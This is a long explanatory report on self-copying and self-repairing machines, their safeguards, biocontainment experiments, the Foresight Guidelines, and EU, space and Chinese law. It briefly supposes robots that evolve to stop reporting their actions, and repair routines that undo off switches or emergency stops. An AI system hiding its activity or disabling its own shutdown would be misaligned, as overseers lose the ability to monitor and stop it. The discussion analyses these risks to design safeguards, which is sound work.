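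The proposed factory would be the size of a desktop machine. Specialised devices inside it would stay in fixed positions and pass parts along, as on an ordinary production line, and people would supply the chemicals. The factory would not need to move about or to find and process its own raw materials, which would make it cheaper and safer. It could still make another factory if its owner wanted one. GiveWell lists among Drexler's proposals production systems that could double their own equipment in under three hours. Growth could therefore be extremely fast even if none of the machines could survive in the wild.

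This removes the economic reason to build a free-living replicator, but somebody might still build one as a weapon. Phoenix thought someone would probably try eventually. He and Drexler nevertheless considered other dangers more likely and more urgent, because the same factories could make large numbers of weapons cheaply. GiveWell's examples include new kinds of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A small group might obtain an arsenal, or rival states might start an arms race. Drexler also complained that fear of grey goo had hampered public debate and distracted from such problems.

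British scientists were more dismissive. Many participants at a 2003 workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The society's full report, published with the Royal Academy of Engineering in July 2004, found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies were interested in developing them. It concluded that they were too far off to concern regulators.

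That was a reasonable guide to what regulators should do in 2004, but weak evidence about what is possible. GiveWell found that the report discussed the subject on only two pages and relied on a few sources, including an exchange of letters between Drexler and a leading critic. A later review by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

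### Why large robots would spread more slowly

A small machine has an advantage in speed. If a robot arm is a tenth as long and its tip moves at the same speed, it completes each movement in a tenth of the time. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 living species with nine real or proposed machines and found that copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass:

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

The time t is in seconds and the mass M in kilograms. Under the formula, a replicator 10,000 times as heavy should take about ten times as long to copy itself. The table compares the formula's results with the times designers have proposed.

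| Design | Mass | Proposed copying time | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small solar-powered robots for use in a desert | 20 kg each | 4.6 months | 14 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's interstellar probe | 443 tons | 54 years | 15 years |

For something as light as a bacterium, the formula gives a copying time of 53 minutes. It is only a rough guide, since the designs differ from it by factors of three to ten and the data come almost entirely from living things. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that machines may follow a different rule. Suthakorn's LEGO robot copied itself much faster than the formula predicts for its weight, but only because it was given complete subsystems.

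Large robots would also have trouble finding the parts to copy themselves. A meadow contains carbon and energy but no motors, chips or bearings, so a robot that escaped into the countryside could not multiply there. It might find such parts in cities, in cars or other robots, but people would notice the thefts. At one doubling a year, 100 escaped robots would need more than 13 years to become a million. They would be visible the whole time, and people would have to remove only about 70 in the first year to stop their numbers from growing. Removing them would be much harder if a government or company deliberately protected them, though the protectors would then be part of the problem too.

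### Would the copies evolve?

A population of self-copying machines might start out harmless and then evolve. Natural selection requires that copies differ, that they pass on their differences, and that those differences affect how successfully they copy themselves. It doesn't require intelligence or intention. For example, if a fault stopped one machine's generation counter from counting down, that machine's descendants would keep multiplying after the others had stopped.

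The self-copying machines built so far do not meet the conditions for evolution. The Cornell cubes made identical copies, so there was no variation for selection to act on, and the C-shaped xenobots did not pass on their shape. But a machine that followed von Neumann's scheme could evolve, because its offspring would inherit any change to its tape.

Most random errors would break a self-copying machine, because engineers design each part to fit particular other parts. If an error gives a gear an extra tooth, the gear jams unless a second error moves its neighbour by the right amount. Animals tolerate mutations better because their bodies adjust as they grow. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles and skin usually grow to match.

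Useful errors would therefore be rare, so finding one would take many attempts. Suppose that one altered copy in a million works better than the original, and that 1,000 machines each make one altered copy per cycle. The first improvement would take about 1,000 years to appear at one cycle a year, but only about 12 days at one cycle every 1,000 seconds. Freitas and Merkle consider microscopic replicators inherently riskier because they might copy themselves up to a million times as fast as large ones. They add that this matters only if the designers were foolish enough to let altered machines work at all.

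### Robots bred on purpose

Some engineers want robots to evolve, because evolution might produce good designs for places that people cannot reach, such as mines, damaged nuclear plants or other planets. These engineers make sure that random changes often produce a working robot. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, describe how it works:

1. Each robot has a digital specification, the equivalent of its DNA. A program selects robots that perform well as parents.
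2. The program mixes the specifications of two parents, or randomly alters that of one.
3. Printers make the body parts for the offspring. Robot arms add ready-made processors, batteries, sensors and motors from a store.
4. The new robot receives its control software and starts work.

Robot evolution differs from ordinary engineering because people design the process, not the robots it produces. Eiben and colleagues expect it to produce many failures along with abilities that nobody predicted, and they see three dangers. The robots could multiply until they used up local space, energy or materials. They could become good at their task in harmful ways, for instance by taking houses apart for the stones. They could also become so capable that they arranged people's lives for them, even with good intentions. The first two dangers would not require great intelligence. Ants and wasps achieve a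 lot through numbers and cooperation, and robots with animal-level intelligence might do serious damage.

Harmful behaviour seems the most immediate of these dangers, because it could appear in a single robot. Robots are much less likely to multiply out of control while each new one requires a central workshop and a supply of processors. Eiben and colleagues say it is conceivable but very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce elsewhere. They are more concerned that robots might evolve to stop reporting what they do, which would leave people poorly informed about what was evolving.

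The technology is at an early stage. A project reported in 2016 produced offspring from two physical parent robots, and a later project aimed to automate the assembly. But Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not yet seem able to reproduce and evolve. In most work up to then, evolution took place in a computer simulation, and researchers built only the winning design.

### The alarm over xenobots

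When Kriegman and colleagues announced in late 2021 that their frog-cell xenobots could copy themselves, many people thought of grey goo. Coghlan and Leins (2021) discussed this possibility in *Will self-replicating 'xenobots' cure diseases, yield new bioweapons*, an article in The Conversation, and called the work a step towards organisms that could replicate indefinitely. *Self-Replicating Xenobots* (2021), a science blog post, acknowledged that the name sounded alarming but said that grey goo was not a concern in this case. Kriegman's team said that the xenobots were confined to a laboratory and easy to destroy.

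The alarm was understandable, partly because the researchers had not expected the result. Michael Levin, one of them, told the University of Vermont that the full frog genome "gave no hint" that the cells could do this. The researchers also welcomed the prospect of spread. In their paper, quoted by Nautilus, they hoped that future technologies might "become more useful as they spread" with little guidance from people.

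But the xenobots' vitamin parts were loose frog cells, which someone had to put in their dish, as Science Friday noted. No pond contains such a supply, so an escaped xenobot would die without offspring. The experiment shows that researchers can overlook an ability to copy, and that this ability is harmless without the right supplies. A xenobot whose cells could feed and divide in the wild would pose risks more like those of a new microbe.

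### Probes that copy themselves between the stars

Several of the limits on Earth would not apply in space. Machines there could use rock and constant sunlight without heating a planet with life on it, and might multiply for centuries before anyone noticed. Slow copying would also matter much less. If a probe like Freitas's doubled its numbers every 54 years, one would become more than 100 billion, roughly the number of stars in the Galaxy, after 37 doublings, or about 2,000 years. Travel would take far longer. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a million years to cross the Galaxy, but that is short compared with the Galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

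In *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any civilisation capable of interstellar travel would eventually build self-copying probes, because it would have to pay only for the first few. Each probe would use the material around a new star to make more and send them onwards. At modest speeds, they would reach every part of the Galaxy within 300 million years. Since no probes are here, Tipler concluded that no other civilisation has ever built them and that humans are probably alone.

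The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that machines multiplying without limit would turn much of the Galaxy's matter into copies of themselves, rather than stopping at a few per star. At 54 years per doubling, the copies of a single probe would match the mass of all the stars after about 118 doublings, or 6,400 years plus travelling time. Sagan and Newman argued that, because of this danger, an intelligent civilisation would never launch such probes and would destroy any that others had launched. The absence of probes would then suggest that civilisations are cautious, rather than that the Galaxy is empty.

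Their explanation requires almost every civilisation to be careful, or the careful ones to be good at policing the rest, since machines from a single careless builder could spread out of control. Tipler's explanation also has a weakness, because a probe programmed to make only a few copies at each star would not consume the Galaxy, and one could be in the asteroid belt today without anyone having noticed. But that limit would have to survive at least 37 generations of copying, at distances where a correction from home would take years or millennia to arrive.

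## How can a self-copying machine be designed so that it can be stopped?

A designer can make a self-copying machine depend on something that people control, such as a part, a fuel or a radio signal, or can build a limit into the machine. These safeguards could work well against accidents and less well against theft, but someone designing a new machine could leave them out. No machine can yet copy itself from raw materials, so the best evidence on how these safeguards might fail comes from engineered bacteria.

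### Parts, fuel and signals that people can withhold

The simplest safeguard is to design the machine to need a "vitamin", a part or material that it cannot make and that does not occur in nature. An escaped machine might keep working until it wore out, but it could not copy itself. If the vitamin were an artificial fuel, the machine would soon stop.

Today's robots already depend on vitamin parts, which they cannot make themselves. Most builders had no choice about this, although IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines* describes such limits as deliberate. RepRap's designers, for instance, wanted their printer to make more of its own parts. A dependence that exists only because of a technical limitation will disappear when someone overcomes that limitation, so designers who want to use the dependence to stop a machine would have to keep it on purpose.

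Withholding a "vitamin", a part the machine needs but cannot make, stops the machine only if that part is missing everywhere it might go. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria engineered so that they cannot make thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria live in the gut, which contains thymidine, and die within 72 hours outside it. A robot that needed copper wire would be much harder to contain, because every city is full of it. The safeguard would also fail if the machine could use a substitute, or if someone sold the missing part on a black market like the one the NASA team foresaw.

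In a broadcast architecture, the machines hold no full building plan. A central computer sends them instructions step by step, and copying stops when the transmissions stop. Freitas and Merkle point out that cells work in a similar way. The nucleus sends out instructions as messenger molecules, and ribosomes follow them to build proteins without holding any plan themselves. In one experiment, blocking a single kind of messenger cut production of its protein by 98%. Machines controlled by broadcast can also be simpler, because they need no memory for the plan, and their operator can quickly switch them to another product.

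A thief who stole such a machine would also need its instructions, but could record them and play them back from another transmitter. Encrypting the transmissions would help, but each machine would then have to contain a key, which the thief might extract.

The nanotechnology company Zyvex combined both safeguards in a scheme called exponential assembly. Tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces would build more arms, doubling in number until the surfaces were full. Freitas and Merkle consider it very safe because the arms would need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside.

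A machine that needs a signal to keep running is safer than one that needs a signal to stop, because it stops if its receiver breaks. The lunar factory, with its remote power cut-off, needs a signal to stop, so if its receiver broke, it could no longer be shut down remotely. The rules of the televised robot-fighting contest BattleBots, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, applied this principle by requiring a robot to cut power to its weapons and drive within one second of losing the signal.

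### Limits built into the machine

A generation counter like the one the NASA team suggested limits the population only if each machine is also limited to a fixed number of copies, as in von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's scheme. Otherwise the original factory could keep making first-generation copies for as long as it lasted.

An expiry date has a similar loophole. If all machines inherit the same calendar date, they all stop on that day. But if each machine lasts for a fixed time after its own completion, the population can continue after individual machines stop. Machines that made one copy a year and expired after five years would still multiply. Expiry dates are most useful for stopping machines that people have lost or forgotten.

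Encrypting the building plan could keep a copying error from disabling a counter or clock in a machine's descendants. With a suitable cipher, changing one bit of the encrypted plan changes about half the bits of the decoded plan, so the offspring gets gibberish and cannot copy itself. The error-correcting codes proposed at Carleton would instead correct the error and let copying continue.

Encryption protects against random errors better than against deliberate tampering. A machine has to hold the key to read its own plan, so a thief who found the key could write a new plan. A generation counter has to change with every generation, so it cannot be stored in a plan that the machine copies unchanged, and it needs separate protection.

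Designers could also route control signals through the whole machine so that no subassembly works by itself. An arm that broke off, or that a thief removed, would be useless until someone rewired it. An audit trail that records which machine made which copy, and when, can help operators discover that two machines out of 1,000 are missing, although it can't stop them. A faulty machine might not report its copies, so operators could also compare the number of machines with the number of vitamin parts they supplied.

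Finally, operators could keep all copying inside a closed site. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, suggests requiring a person to carry out one step, such as shovelling in the raw material or fitting a final fuse. Sitaker also suggests using two types of machine, each able to build the other type but not its own. Either type could produce any number of the other, but growth would be exponential only if both were building at once.

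The ratings in this table follow from how each safeguard works, not from tests.

| Safeguard | Against accident | Against theft | How a determined builder could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin part or artificial fuel | Strong | Strong while suppliers refuse to sell | Make the part or design it out |
| Broadcast architecture | Strong | Moderate | Add a memory that holds the plan |
| Encrypted plan | Strong against copying errors | Weak once the thief has the key | Write a new plan |
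| Limit on generations | Moderate | Weak | Leave out the counter |
| Expiry date | Moderate | Weak | Leave out the clock |
| No independent subassemblies | Moderate | Moderate | Rewire the parts |
| Audit trail | Helps to find lost machines | Helps to trace stolen ones | Turn off reporting |
| Closed site | Strong while sealed | Depends on the guards | Build somewhere else |

### The Foresight Guidelines

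Most of these safeguards appear in the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored a workshop in Monterey on 19–21 February 1999. The Foresight Institute is a Californian non-profit founded in response to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. The workshop's 12 participants included Drexler, Merkle and Neil Jacobstein, who later led most of the revisions to the guidelines.

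The drafters were still debating whether the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines were ready for wide publication in April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine about the dangers of self-replicating technologies. Joy then commented on a draft and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The first public version came out on 14 June, according to the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

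Its central rule is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It also discourages evolution in self-copying manufacturing systems and calls for information to be copied without errors.

The Foresight Guidelines were modeled on the rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced those rules in the 1970s and later relaxed them. Privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review even though they did not have to. This is encouraging, but the NIH rules had something definite to regulate because biologists could already do the experiments, whereas in 2000 nobody could build the machines that the Foresight Guidelines covered.

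Zyvex was the first company to support the Guidelines. Its chief executive, James Von Ehr, wanted funding bodies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow them. But Zyvex employed Merkle and Freitas, who had helped write the Guidelines, so its support is weak evidence of what the rest of the industry thought. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

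Dyson thought the Guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later, as they had relaxed the DNA rules. He was most interested in encryption as a defence against hijacking, and wondered whether cells had evolved something similar to stop viruses from taking over their genes. Freitas and Merkle, who report his comments, also thought the Guidelines were considerably stricter than the principles that companies engineering living replicators had agreed to.

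In 2004 the Foresight Institute made the Guidelines even stricter and turned them into scorecards developers could use to rate themselves. It advised manufacturers not to use self-replicating machines, because Drexler and Phoenix had argued that they were unnecessary. Any that were built should depend on things available only where people deliberately supplied them.

The drafters knew that their rules would not stop everyone. They warned that if a ban on the technology were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% would still develop it. Jacobstein accepts that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls, so he suggests monitoring and an "immune system" of defensive machines. But he notes that attackers might turn such a system against itself, as in autoimmune disease.

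### Bacteria that need an artificial nutrient

Bacteria copy themselves from raw materials, so they are the nearest tested case. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, made the gut bacterium *E. coli* dependent on bipA, a synthetic amino acid. Amino acids are the building blocks of proteins. The experiment took three steps:

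1. The researchers started with a strain that had a spare "word" in its genetic code and made that word stand for bipA.
2. They redesigned essential enzymes to fit around bipA, which has a different shape from any natural amino acid. Without it, the enzymes would fold badly and stop working.
3. They spread the bacteria on a medium without bipA and counted the colonies that grew. Dividing this by the number of living cells spread gave the escape frequency.

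One strain with two redesigned enzymes produced no colonies for three days, but a few appeared between the fourth and seventh days. The researchers sequenced seven escapees from this strain and a related one. In all seven, a mutation had disabled the protein that normally destroys misfolded proteins, so enzymes containing the wrong amino acid could remain intact and function well enough to keep the cell alive.

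The safeguard had therefore relied on the cell's quality control, which the researchers had not redesigned. A factory could have the same weakness if its inspection system were all that stopped it from using a crude substitute for a vitamin part.

Mandell and colleagues then made it harder for the cell to substitute ordinary amino acids for bipA. They detected no escapes in 14 days, using a test that could detect about two escapes per trillion cells.

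Other organisms have escaped more often. The strain in *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* contains a toxin and can make the antidote only with the right nutrient. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* describes 18 strains that need the drug theophylline. In *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, Hoffmann and Cai (2024) made yeast depend on the hormone estradiol.

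| Organism | What it needs | Escape frequency |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* with a toxin and antidote | Synthetic amino acid | 14 per million cell divisions |
| 18 bacterial strains | Theophylline | 1.8 to 29 per million cells, or fewer |
| *E. coli* missing one gene | One natural nutrient | 9 per billion cells |
| *E. coli* missing two genes | Two natural nutrients | 9 per billion cells |
| Best yeast strain | Estradiol | Under 10 per billion cells |
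| *E. coli* with redesigned enzymes | bipA | None detected (limit about 2 per trillion) |

The NIH considers up to ten escapees per billion cells acceptable, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*. That limit may be too loose in practice, because a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria and would contain about 10,000 escapees at that rate. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* warns that cells will almost certainly escape a single-gene kill switch in a population large enough for field use. Kill switches also share a weakness with machines that need a signal to stop, because a cell can escape if a mutation breaks its switch.

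Adding safeguards does not necessarily multiply their effect. In experiments by Mandell and colleagues, bacteria that needed two natural nutrients escaped about as often as those that needed one. These bacteria could also grow on the remains of dead bacteria, which contained those nutrients, whereas the bipA-dependent strains could not. Combining two redesigned enzymes worked much better, particularly when they tolerated different substitutes for bipA, because a change that rescued one could then harm the other.

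In *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution*, Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues grew one of the bipA-dependent strains for about 100 days while cutting its bipA supply roughly a thousandfold. None of the three populations escaped its dependence on bipA, but all evolved to grow normally on a tenth of the amount their ancestors needed. The mutations affected proteins that move substances in and out of the cell, which probably changed how the cells handled bipA. Dependence on a nutrient could therefore keep working as a safeguard if the nutrient is completely absent from nature, but become less effective over time if it is only scarce.

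These results are only a rough guide to machines. There would be far fewer robots than bacteria, and at ten escapes per billion, a population of a million robots would have only about a 1% chance of containing even one escapee. But nobody knows the rate for robots, and a faulty software update could disable a safeguard in all of them at once. The experiments also tested the safeguards against chance mutations, not against a skilled person trying to defeat them.

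### When a machine can do without its supplier

Self-repair and other kinds of resilience can make these safeguards less effective. A group of robots with a large store of chips can survive the loss of its supplier, but it can also keep copying after people cut off the supply. If it can continue for a time L and doubles in time T, it will grow by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If the machines doubled in number every year, a two-year reserve would let the group quadruple. Operators would then have to remove the machines faster than they copied themselves or wait for the reserve to run out.

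The conflict is much less serious for slow machines. A robot on another planet might have to tolerate two weeks without a signal. At one doubling a year, the population would grow by less than 3% in that time. Drexler's imagined machine, which copied itself every 1,000 seconds, could in principle double about 1,200 times in the same two weeks. Large robots can therefore be given some independence that would be reckless to give microscopic ones.

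Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that local control is more robust and adaptable than central control, but they prefer central control for safety. They also ask whether each of several controllers should have full authority or whether they should have to cooperate. Suppose three stations can each send permission to copy, and each is in contact with the machines 95% of the time, independently of the others:

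| Permission required from | Time during which copying can continue | Stations that must refuse to stop it | Stations a thief must control to restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one station | 99.99% | 3 | 1 |
| Any two stations | 99.3% | 2 | 2 |
| All three stations | 85.7% | 1 | 3 |

Requiring two stations looks like a good compromise, since the machines lose less than 1% of their working time and no single station can restart them. But the figures are based on the assumption that the stations fail independently. A shared fault could stop all the machines, as happened to Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan.

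### When repair undoes a safeguard

A repair routine might treat a safeguard as damage. If operators disabled a robot's gripper to stop it from building copies, a routine that compared the robot with its stored description would register the gripper as broken and replace it. Robots that adapt their behaviour raise a similar problem. Cully's six-legged robot found a new gait after one leg lost power, and would have done the same if someone had cut that leg's power on purpose. To stop such a robot reliably, people would have to cut power to the whole machine.

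The NASA team listed four abilities that a machine would need to disable its own off switch, including inspecting itself and rebuilding its hardware. A thorough self-repair system would provide both of these. Designers could prevent the repair system from touching the safety parts and make the machine stop whenever one of them failed. But then a worn-out radio could end a mission where no mechanic can reach the machine, which is where self-repair is most valuable.

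Alternatively, operators could update the stored description so that the routine accepts the disabled part as correct. This would work only if they updated every copy, including any backups the robot kept.

Making modules easy to exchange can also make a robot harder to stop. The Truss Links are easy to exchange partly because each has its own motors, batteries and computer, whereas the Foresight guidelines call for subassemblies that do not work independently. A designer could require each module to get permission from the robot it joined, but if that robot's controller failed, its healthy modules would be useless too.

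### Keeping repair and dropping copying

Many operators want machines that last rather than multiply. Robots that repair themselves with modules from a store cannot multiply out of control, because they can never outnumber the sets of modules that people send them.

Robots that make their own spares are harder to limit, because a complete set of spares can be assembled into a second robot. A designer could leave the robots unable to make one essential part, such as the controller, or have their workshop release a new part only in exchange for the worn one. Leaving out an ability seems safer than adding a rule, since a faulty or altered workshop might ignore the exchange rule but still could not make a controller.

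Where people want rapid growth, they can limit copying to factories. Freitas and Merkle suggest that self-copying factories in a controlled environment could make products that cannot copy themselves. A tiny medical device, for example, could be simpler, smaller and more efficient without the equipment for copying. Doctors would inject it and remove it when it had done its job. The machines inside the factory could also be unable to copy themselves, as in Drexler and Phoenix's desktop design.

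If such a factory could make almost anything, someone with the right plans could still use it to build a self-copying machine with no safeguards. The Foresight drafters therefore wanted to restrict the manufacturing technology to responsible users while leaving most of its products freely available. This restriction would be hard to enforce if each factory could make another, because one dishonest owner could supply many more.

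## Which laws apply now, and what new rules have been proposed?

Safety and liability law already covers much of what a self-repairing or self-copying robot might do on Earth. But lawmakers wrote it for machines that a person or company is responsible for, and how it applies becomes unclear when a machine changes or multiplies in a way nobody planned. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews US, British and EU policy on AI systems that act in the physical world. It lists whether such a system should be allowed to build others among the questions policymakers have neglected.

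The European Union has some of the most detailed rules for robots. Its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it to work. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation after an accident. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Courts have therefore not yet been able to apply either law to a robot that rebuilds or copies itself.

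The Machinery Regulation exempts machines designed for military or police use, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. Columbia's Truss Links and Cornell's cubes would probably have been exempt as research machines. The Regulation would apply once a company used such robots for ordinary work.

### A robot that rebuilds its own arm

Suppose a warehouse robot burns out its elbow motor and fits a stronger one from a scrapped machine. The arm now moves faster and hits harder. Under the Machinery Regulation, this is a "substantial modification" if it meets four conditions:

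1. The change happens after the robot has been sold or put into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The robot therefore needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

According to the Regulation's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its rules, a repair is not a substantial modification if the machine still meets the safety requirements. Fitting an identical motor would therefore be an ordinary repair, but fitting a stronger one could well be a substantial modification, because the robot's old safety settings might no longer protect people nearby.

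Anyone who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for that machine. They must assess it again and declare, on their sole responsibility, that it meets the requirements. But the rule applies only to a "natural or legal person", meaning a human or an organisation such as a company, and a robot is neither. If a robot modifies itself, the duties seem most likely to fall on the company that uses it, especially if the company switched on the self-repair function or left scrap within the robot's reach. A company that knew nothing about the change could argue that it had not carried out any modification. In a private home, there might be nobody responsible for reassessing the robot, since the rule exempts people who modify their own machines for non-professional use.

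If a robot is sold as self-repairing, however, its maker has planned for such changes, so they are not substantial modifications and the maker stays responsible for them. The maker's original risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable as an intended result of the machine's "self-evolving behaviour". A sensible maker would probably give the robot a list of approved parts and test the combinations, because it could not assess every salvaged motor the robot might use.

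The EU Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Its recitals describe machines that learn new actions and become more autonomous, so the term was apparently meant for software that learns rather than bodies that change. Some of the requirements would still be useful for robots that alter their own bodies. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, which would rule out leaving that space to look for scrap. Its emergency stop must work at all times, and a stop command must hold until someone deliberately releases it. A repair routine would therefore break the rules if it treated an emergency stop as damage and undid it.

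People must also be able to correct such a machine at any time. Perlo and colleagues ask what this means for a highly autonomous robot. It might mean adjusting the robot's actions as it works or sending it new software. It is also unclear who should monitor the robot.

### If the rebuilt arm hurts someone

Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product entered service. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the maker's control. Control includes authorising or consenting to a change, so a company that sells a robot designed to rebuild itself would have trouble arguing that it had not consented to the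 robot's modifications.

The European Union explains in the Directive's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, that when an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the modified product should count as entering service at the time of the change, and a new ten-year period for claims should begin. A robot that substantially changed itself every few years could therefore expose its maker to claims for as long as it lasted.

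If the change was outside the maker's control, liability passes to whoever substantially modified the product and put it back into service, which again must be a person or company. The firm that made the scavenged motor would probably not be held liable unless the motor itself was faulty, because being fitted to the wrong arm does not make a motor defective.

Victims would also find it hard to show what the robot had done to itself, but the Directive requires courts to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Courts must also presume one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The recitals count a failure to provide legally required logs as such a breach. Makers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of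 the time, which could be an important defence if a robot invents its own repairs. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, notes that the Directive has limited coverage of products that keep learning, so judges will have to settle many of these questions.

### A factory whose robots build more robots

Planned copying fits more easily into the law. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that makes machines for its own use counts as their manufacturer, even if it never sells one. Each new robot must meet the safety requirements before it starts work. Robots arranged and controlled to work as a whole also count as one machine, so the company must assess the dangers of their interactions as well as those of each robot.

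The Product Liability Directive also treats anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer. Its definition of a product includes "digital manufacturing files", which contain the information automated tools need to produce an object. Both the machine and its tape in von Neumann's scheme would therefore be products. A company that sold a flawed plan for a robot could be liable for injuries caused by robots that others built from it.

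The Directive is harder to apply to unplanned copying. If a faulty robot builds an extra copy that leaves the site and injures a passer-by, the owner could argue that it never put the copy into service, which is a defence under the Directive. The victim might have a stronger claim over the parent robot, which the owner did put into service, because a robot that builds unwanted copies is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. But the period for claims over the parent normally ends ten years after it entered service, and its descendants could still be multiplying then.

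The table gives the likeliest reading of the two laws.

| Event | Who must ensure the machine is safe | Who pays if it injures someone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fits an identical spare motor | Original maker | Original maker, if the robot is defective |
| Robot fits a stronger motor, as its maker planned | Original maker | Original maker |
| Robot fits a stronger motor, which nobody planned | Probably the company using it | Original maker if it kept control; otherwise probably the company using it |
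| Factory builds robots for its own use | Company that runs the factory | The same company, perhaps with the supplier of the plans |
| Robot builds a copy that nobody wanted | Unclear | Probably the maker of the parent |

The Directive would help little if copies spread widely. People can use it to claim compensation for injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not for damage to property used only for work. Claims for stripped woodland or a dismantled public building would fall under other laws.

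### The AI Act after its 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" AI, including AI that performs safety functions in certain products. Robots were originally going to fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Perlo and colleagues called the overlap confusing. For example, one law requires companies to keep safety records for a year and the other for at least six months.

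An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*) removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Makers should then be able to assess the whole machine once, without a separate AI Act assessment for its safety component, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

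The Machinery Regulation's rules for self-evolving machines will apply from January 2027, but the additional AI requirements may not apply until August 2028. Those requirements include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which would be especially useful for robots that change themselves.

For AI that remains under the Act, *Recital 128* treats learning much as the Machinery Regulation does. Changes that a system makes to itself as it learns are not substantial modifications if its provider determined them in advance and included them in the original assessment. The Act mentions self-replication only in software. Recital 110 lists models that copy themselves among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose AI.

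### Copies made in space

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise it. A government that licensed a self-copying factory on the Moon would have to keep supervising that factory and its copies, and the treaty sets no end date for this duty.

Liability for damage is less certain because it depends on who launched the object. A robot made from lunar soil was never launched, but its imported chips were. The Liability Convention of 1972 counts the component parts of a launched object as part of it, so a lawyer might argue that the state that launched the chips is liable for the robot. That argument would fail for copies made by a factory with full closure, because they would contain no imported parts. Ownership is clearer, since Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty covers objects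 constructed on the Moon as well as those landed there.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids any state to appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies by use, occupation or other means. A self-replicating factory on the Moon would raise this issue mainly if its copies kept multiplying. If factories the size of NASA's lunar design, 120 metres across, doubled in number every two years, one factory's copies would cover the whole Moon in about 63 years. They would have taken the best sites near the poles long before that. The United States and its partners in the Artemis Accords hold that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation, but the treaty does not specify how much land a user may occupy.

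The international Committee on Space Research publishes planetary protection guidelines to stop missions from carrying Earth life to places where it might survive or confuse the search for native life. A typical Mars lander may carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Most missions to the Moon face much lighter requirements, so these guidelines would do little to limit a lunar factory. On Mars, a spore count before launch would poorly predict the risk, because later generations of robots might carry surviving microbes into wetter ground that the original lander was never meant to visit.

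### China and the United States

Much of China's policy on humanoid robots consists of guidance and technical standards. In guidelines published in July 2024, Shanghai industry bodies asked makers to ensure that humanoids do not threaten human security and to prepare warning systems and emergency responses. In early 2026, a standards committee under the industry ministry issued a national framework for humanoid standards that includes safety and ethics. Perlo and colleagues expected China to produce some of the world's most comprehensive rules for embodied AI. They pointed to its controls on software updates for autonomous vehicles, because officials feared the updates could hide defects. Similar controls on robots would cover software changes but not physical repairs made without an update, such as a robot replacing its own motor.

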